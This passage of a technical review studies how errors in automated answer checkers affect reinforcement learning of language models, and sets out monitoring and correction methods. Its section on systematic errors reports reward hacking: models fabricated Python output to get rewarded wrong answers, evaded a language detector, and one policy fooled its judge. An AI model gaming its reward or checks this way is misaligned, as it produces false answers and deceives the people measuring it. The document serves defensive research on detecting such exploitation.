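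$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad s = p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+$$

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. Above zero, accuracy climbs towards 1. At zero it drifts, and below zero it falls towards 0.

The team tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B. They treated the unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random. They trained the model for 1,410 steps and repeated every setting five times. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the 594 validation problems before training.

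| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results in every row go in the predicted direction. The model still improves somewhat even when the checker rejects 70 per cent of correct programs, but its performance collapses when *J* is just below zero.

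The theory also predicts that every run with a positive *J* eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment cannot confirm this because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open. Their analysis also implies that the prediction does not hold with a KL penalty, which many training recipes add to keep the policy close to its starting point. Accuracy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point is lower when *J* is lower, so extra training does not make up for a noisy checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a KL penalty and a fixed number of epochs in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

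An ordinary mathematics checker, with 7 per cent false negatives and almost no false positives, has a *J* of about 0.93. According to the equation, learning at an accuracy of 50 per cent is then only about 7 per cent slower than with a perfect checker. That is hard to reconcile with the lasting gap that Huang and colleagues found between math-verify and the hybrid.

One possible explanation is that *J* varies between questions, which an average doesn't show. If the checker rejects every answer to a question, its false-negative rate on that question is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0, so *J* is 0. A checker with an average *J* of 0.86 may have a *J* of 1 on 86 per cent of the questions and 0 on the rest. More training improves the model's performance on the first group but not on the second, unless skills learned on the first carry over.

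### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*J* also assumes that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, such as those triggered by a completion's format or a particular word.

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited questions of this kind and grade them exactly, so the team always knew the true accuracy. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO. Accuracy in the table is the share of correct answers on 500 new questions, with 16 attempts at each.

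| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any completion with a `\[` formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects any completion without one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any completion containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
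| Accepts any completion containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm to Qwen3, because the model changed its format and then learned as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo3 filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic. But learning to avoid false negatives takes time, and when OLMo3 had to learn to use `\[`, it was still 9 points behind after 500 steps.

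Systematic false positives had different effects depending on the trigger word. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every completion earned the reward, there was no training signal left and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models wrote code, invented its output and gave that as the answer.

No value of *J* can explain the collapse. A checker whose only error is accepting some wrong answers still accepts every correct one, so its *J* cannot fall below 0, where the theory predicts drift. The model collapsed because a policy learns methods of answering, which don't guarantee correct answers. Fake code earned the reward every time, while careful arithmetic earned it only when it produced the right answer.

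To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute each completion's advantage from the true rewards, then average it over the completions that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those completions tend to be better than others for the same question. The team used three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo3 and trained one model per phrase, about 60 in all. Four of them show the pattern:

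| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model stopped producing it before it could do harm. A team that finds a false positive in its own checker can make the same estimate before training if it has a sample of completions with reliable labels. Egashira and colleagues used a sample of 10,240 completions.

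The estimate holds only for the model that produced the sample. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the two base models did not affect it. The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the base models did not exploit it.

For answer checkers, the most relevant of these errors is the numerical tolerance. Accepting any answer within 10 per cent of the correct one rewarded the models for estimating, and by about step 50 the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer they wrote. Allowing errors on only one side halved the accepted range and lowered the initial error rate, but it made the results worse. It probably taught the models to overshoot or undershoot.

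The instruction-tuned model was even more sensitive, because it could already get close to most answers. It collapsed at every tolerance the team tried except 10<sup>−4</sup>, the one used in the cascade that Xin audited, and there it stopped improving early. The danger depends on the dataset, because near misses are more likely with sums of long decimals than with competition problems that have small integer answers.

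The pattern held across three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32B model. Real checkers seldom have a fault as simple as a magic word, and not every systematic false positive leads to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose unit tests accepted some wrong programs. In three model families, the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi also report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while performance on separate tests hardly changed. The models had apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that passed the tests.

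### Which kind of error costs more

Rad and colleagues conclude from their two runs at *J* = 0.3 that false positives do more damage than false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports the opposite, that accuracy fell faster with false negatives. It also reports that sampling more completions per question did not close the gap to training with a clean reward.

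| | Rad and colleagues | *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs* | Egashira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Python programs | GSM8K word problems | Decimal sums |
| Models | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B |
| Injected errors | Random flips, 70% of one kind | Controlled rates of each kind | Random flips, 50% of one kind |
| Costlier error | False positives | False negatives | False positives for Qwen3, false negatives for OLMo3 |

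Rad and colleagues' equation suggests a way to reconcile these results. At equal *J*, the two kinds of error differ only in their effect on the standard deviation of the rewards, √(*s*(1 − *s*)), by which GRPO divides. This number is larger with false positives when accuracy is below 50 per cent and with false negatives when accuracy is above it, and dividing by a larger number slows learning more.

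Accuracy stayed below 21 per cent throughout the programming experiment. At the starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, the equation predicts that the model learns 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives, assuming very large groups of completions. With the groups of eight that the team used, 73 per cent of groups in the false-negative run would have no accepted completion, and the predicted ratio is only about 1.25. The direction still matches the result, since the run with false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues instead explain the result by pointing out that errors shrink faster late in training if there are no false negatives, but that would favour the run with false positives.

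GSM8K consists of school problems, and even small Qwen models probably solve more than half of them for much of a training run. False negatives should then do more harm than false positives, as the ICML paper found. OLMo3 also fits this explanation, since it finished well above 50 per cent and lost 13.5 points to false negatives but only 6.1 to false positives. Qwen3 does not, because it also finished well above 50 per cent but lost more to false positives. The difference was only 1.9 points, but the explanation remains a conjecture until somebody injects both kinds of error at several levels of accuracy with the same model and task.

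The dispute concerns random errors at equal rates, so it has limited bearing on the choice of checker. Real rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so most of the errors a team can fix are false negatives. But among systematic errors, false positives are the greater concern, because the worst outcomes all came from ones that the policy could produce at will. A repair that recovers a few per cent of correct answers is not worth making if it also lets the policy produce such false positives.

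### A narrow set of models and benchmarks

Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The few results from other model families suggest that the choice of family affects the results. In one study they survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, although *J* was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

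Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. *J* is 0 for random rewards, so the model should not learn from them. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in its earlier training. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on MATH-500, and Huang and colleagues included both MATH-500 and AIME 2024 in their benchmarks. Comparing two checkers on the same model removes part of the problem, because both runs start with the same memorised material, but one run may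 still draw out more of it. Egashira and colleagues avoid the issue by generating new sums, though this makes the task much simpler.

The other difficulty is chance variation between seeds. If the final score has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a gain of 2.3 points is only 1.6 times that. With three runs per checker, the standard deviation of the difference between the average scores falls to 0.8 points, and the same gain would be hard to attribute to chance. Few teams have the compute for six three-day runs on 32 GPUs, but a smaller model or a shorter run would often be enough to show whether a new checker helps at all.

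## Measuring errors while the model trains

A rule-based checker's error rate can change during training, even though the checker normally gives the same string the same verdict throughout. The rate is an average over the policy's answers, and training changes those answers. A labelled sample from before training therefore estimates the error rate only on the starting policy's answers.

### How an early test goes out of date

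The form of a model's answers can shift during training. In the scorer comparison described earlier, the checker stayed the same, but Qwen3-8B scored about three points lower under math-verify after training, mostly because it often stopped boxing its answers.

As the policy improves, it also solves harder questions, whose answers can be harder to check. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that judges solutions without a gold answer rejected 49.0 per cent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 per cent of correct solutions to the easiest quarter.

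False positives can change fastest, because training makes any wrong answer that earns the reward more frequent. When the policy learned to fool the judge in a run by Huang and colleagues, the reward had agreed with independent grades for about 450 steps, so a sample labelled at step 400 would probably have looked fine.

Egashira and colleagues note that the rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors can change. It is less clear how much it changes for ordinary answer checkers. Gupta and Joshi call drift a hypothesis for any checker that has a gold answer. Their main evidence is again the verifier that had no gold answer, which rejected 68 per cent of wrong solutions at first but only 17 per cent once stronger models wrote them. That study involved no reinforcement learning.

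### An audit of completions during GRPO

Xu and colleagues looked for false negatives during training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 Big-Math questions for 12 epochs (passes through the data). Each model generated eight completions per question in every epoch, or about 480,000 in all. The researchers used PRIME's checker to assign rewards, then had language models re-grade the completions using the method from the team's audit of 226,000 rejections.

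| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions with at least one false negative by the end, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% |
| The same, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.5% |
| Completions that were false negatives, average over steps | about 20% |
| Questions with no accepted completion, early in training | 50% |
| Questions with no correct completion according to the judges, at the same point | 35% |

The first two figures are cumulative. A question stays in the count after one false negative, so the curve can only rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that it rose because the models were exploring new answer formats, but it would also rise if the checker's error rate were constant. With 96 completions per question, independent errors on 0.7 per cent of completions would affect about half the questions by the end. To detect a change in the error rate, the team would have to count the affected questions separately in each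 epoch.

If errors affected 20 per cent of completions independently, 83 per cent of questions would have had at least one error after the first epoch, but only about half had one after twelve. For Qwen2.5-7B, the affected questions must therefore have had errors on about 43 per cent of their completions on average, which is strong evidence that the errors cluster in certain questions.

The gap between 50 and 35 per cent narrowed later in training, because the rising success rate made the checker more likely to accept at least one completion. But the share of false negatives stayed high throughout, so 12 epochs were not enough for the policy to learn to avoid them.

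These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary dataset, because the team chose questions on which at most one of four completions from a DeepSeek model had passed. This filter also selects questions whose correct answers the checker rejects.

### How policies adapt to false negatives

GRPO can teach a policy to avoid a false negative if the policy sometimes writes the answer in a form the checker accepts. Suppose all eight completions for a question are correct, but the checker rejects six because their answers are not boxed. The two boxed completions get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update makes boxed answers more common but contains no information about mathematics. Once every completion boxes its answer, the false-negative rate on that question has fallen from 75 per cent to zero, with no change to the checker.

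| Checker's fault | What the policy did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects answers in English | Switched to Chinese | Artificial: researchers added the fault |
| Rejects completions with a `\[` formula | Stopped writing them | Artificial: researchers added the fault |
| math-verify misses answers without a box | Added `\boxed{}` | Ordinary: an unmodified library |

The first two cases come from Egashira and colleagues, who added the faults to a perfect checker for sums. The third comes from the xVerify study, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, and is the best evidence that such adaptation occurs in practice. A box is an easy case because the model can learn one habit that works for every question, but it cannot adapt this way when the parser is unable to read the gold answer.

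A policy that has adapted to one checker may score badly under another in the final evaluation. A team can check for this by grading the final completions with both checkers and reading the cases where the grades differ.

### A monitoring routine

The routine below combines the methods of these studies with the tests from earlier sections. The sample sizes are suggestions.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
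| Every step | Count exceptions, timeouts and empty extractions. List the most frequent extracted answers. |
| Every checkpoint | Label 200 random rejections and 100 random acceptances, and report the rates by answer type. |
| After a change of library, parser runtime, wrapper or prompt | Rerun every stored test and score a batch of old completions with both versions. |

The counts at every step take almost no compute and can catch a crude exploit early. If thousands of completions on different questions end in "{", that string will become the most common extracted answer within a few steps.

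The team should draw the checkpoint samples before any filter removes groups of answers that all got the same verdict, since those groups include the questions where the checker rejects every answer. Using the same few hundred questions each time makes checkpoints easier to compare, and a second sample from the current training batch covers the rest of the dataset. The labels must come from people or from a judge that isn't used in the reward, because a judge that is used there would repeat its own mistakes in the labels. It is best to hide the checker's verdict and the step number from the labeller. If the judge is a hosted model, having it relabel 50 old answers at each checkpoint shows whether its provider has changed it.

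The invented results below, for 10,000 completions at each checkpoint, show why both samples are necessary.

| Step | Accepted | Correct among 200 rejections | Wrong among 100 acceptances | False omission rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 10 | 0 | 5% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 22 | 0 | 11% | 9.9% |
| 400 | 7,000 | 52 | 6 | 26% | 10.6% |

The false omission rate rises fivefold as the policy improves, while the false-negative rate hardly changes. The six wrong acceptances at step 400 matter more. They suggest about 420 false positives, which comparing average rewards would not reveal. At that step, the checker accepts 70 per cent of completions and 73.6 per cent are correct. This gap is smaller than at step 200 because false positives and false negatives partly cancel.

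Samples of this size detect only large changes. A rise in the false omission rate from 15 to 25 per cent is about 2.5 standard errors, while a rise from 15 to 20 per cent is only 1.3. Rates by answer type are even less certain, so a team may have to pool several checkpoints to draw conclusions about sets or intervals. Even one confirmed false positive is reason to search the stored completions for others like it, whatever the estimated rate.

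Old completions are also useful when software changes. If a new math-verify release or a different ANTLR runtime changes 30 verdicts out of 10,000, somebody can read all 30 before training resumes. If the prompt changes, the team also needs a fresh labelled sample, because the old completions no longer represent what the policy will write.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

Cai and colleagues adjust the training update instead of fixing the checker's errors. They assume the checker accepts every wrong answer with the same probability ρ<sup>+</sup> and rejects every correct one with the same probability ρ<sup>−</sup>.

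The backward correction replaces the checker's reward *r* with an estimate of the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

The forward correction uses a weight *w* to multiply the gradient of the completion's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the completion more likely:

$$w = \begin{cases}\rho^- & \text{if the checker accepts}\\ \rho^- - 1 & \text{if it rejects}\end{cases}$$

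With the rates in the paper's main synthetic test, ρ<sup>+</sup> = 0.1 and ρ<sup>−</sup> = 0.2, the values are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average for a correct answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction restores the true averages, but it needs both error rates and amplifies chance variation when its denominator is small. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. On average, it has no direct effect on correct answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Correct answers then become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

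Neither correction works if a team feeds the new values into GRPO. Both are linear functions of the original reward, so GRPO cancels them when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with two acceptances out of eight, an accepted completion gets an advantage of +1.73 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update. For the backward version they may subtract the average of the other completions in the group, and they scale by a fixed or slowly changing number.

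The table also shows a weakness in the argument for the forward correction. The corrected values are the checker's rewards minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but argue that the constant still matters with small batches, clipping and a KL penalty. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Removing GRPO's normalisation also affects training. For example, when the checker rejects all eight answers in a group, the update now pushes the policy away from all of them, whereas GRPO would have ignored the group.

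Cai and colleagues also trained with deliberately wrong estimates of ρ<sup>−</sup>, from 0.1 to 0.3 when the true value was 0.2, and the forward correction's results changed little. Users can therefore work with a rough estimate, but the result may also mean that the exact rate contributes little. Repeating the experiment with an arbitrary constant in place of the estimate would show how much the rate matters.

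### Estimating the rate during training

The forward correction uses a false-negative rate estimated by a judge, TinyV, which re-examines a random 10 per cent of the rejections. Suppose a step produces 1,024 completions, of which the checker accepts 400 and rejects 624. TinyV checks about 62 of the rejections and overturns 5. Dividing 5 by the sampling rate of 0.1 gives about 50 false negatives among all the rejections, so the estimated rate is 50/(50 + 400), or 11.1 per cent.

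The estimate would have been 7.0 per cent with 3 overturned answers and 16.7 per cent with 8. To smooth out this noise, the method keeps 90 per cent of the previous estimate at each step and adds 10 per cent of the new one. After a sudden change in the checker's behaviour, the smoothed estimate takes about seven steps to move halfway to the new value.

The estimate depends on the judge's accuracy, which the published counts give some reason to doubt. In one run, 9.3 per cent of all completions went to TinyV, which overturned the checker's rejection of 27 per cent of them. If those completions were a tenth of the rejections, the checker had rejected 93 per cent of all completions and its estimated false-negative rate was nearly 80 per cent, far above any rate in the labelled samples. Either the run used a different sampling rate or TinyV accepted many wrong answers.

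### Gains under synthetic and real noise

In the main synthetic test, Qwen and Llama models trained with either correction scored close to those trained with clean rewards. A harder test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and made errors depend on the answer's format. The false-positive rate was 20 per cent, and the false-negative rate was 5 per cent for some formats and 45 per cent for others. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3 before training and 17.6 after training without correction. It reached 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

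Uncorrected noise also damaged other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent. With either correction it stayed at about 74.

The gains are smaller with the errors of a real checker:

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
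| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Judge alone | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules, with some rejections sent to the judge | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| The same, with the forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beats plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the gain comes from the two AIME sets of 30 problems each, and without them the gain is about half a point. The 7B model's gain is spread over all six benchmarks and is more convincing.

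Sending rejections to the judge without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models. This suggests that using TinyV's verdicts does not always help, although Xu and colleagues got better results when they used TinyV on every rejection.

The method fails when wrong gold answers match the model's own mistakes. In an experiment by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi survey, the forward correction did not help on such data even with the true noise rates, probably because no single rate describes the errors. On a question with a wrong gold answer, the reward favours a mistake that the model often makes, and a correction based on the dataset's average error rate cannot reverse that. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the gold answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the gold answers solved the problem.

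### What to report

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol to make such studies comparable. The table sorts the protocol's main items by the resources they would require from a team training with a rule-based checker.

| Extra cost | Items |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Checker, version, extraction settings and coverage; the grader used for final scores; final and best checkpoints; results by question category; code and verdicts |
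| A few days of labelling | False-positive and false-negative rates with intervals, at the start and end of training; independent grades beside the reward; a check of the gold answers; adversarial probes of any judge |
| More sampling | The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct; benchmarks newer than the model; a test for memorised questions |
| More training runs | Several seeds; a second model family; baselines with random rewards and with rewards for format alone |

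A small team has time for the first two rows. Labelling 200 rejections and 100 acceptances at the start and again at the end means checking 600 answers, which takes about five hours at 30 seconds each. Hard answers will take longer. The protocol also covers rewards without gold answers, which don't concern this kind of checker, and it warns against judging the health of training by entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is.

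Running the baselines in the last row multiplies the compute needed. A team with enough compute for only one more run could choose the baseline that rewards format alone, since a policy can raise its score just by learning to box its answers. If that run gains 8 points and the run with the full reward gains 10, better mathematics may account for only 2 of the 10 points.
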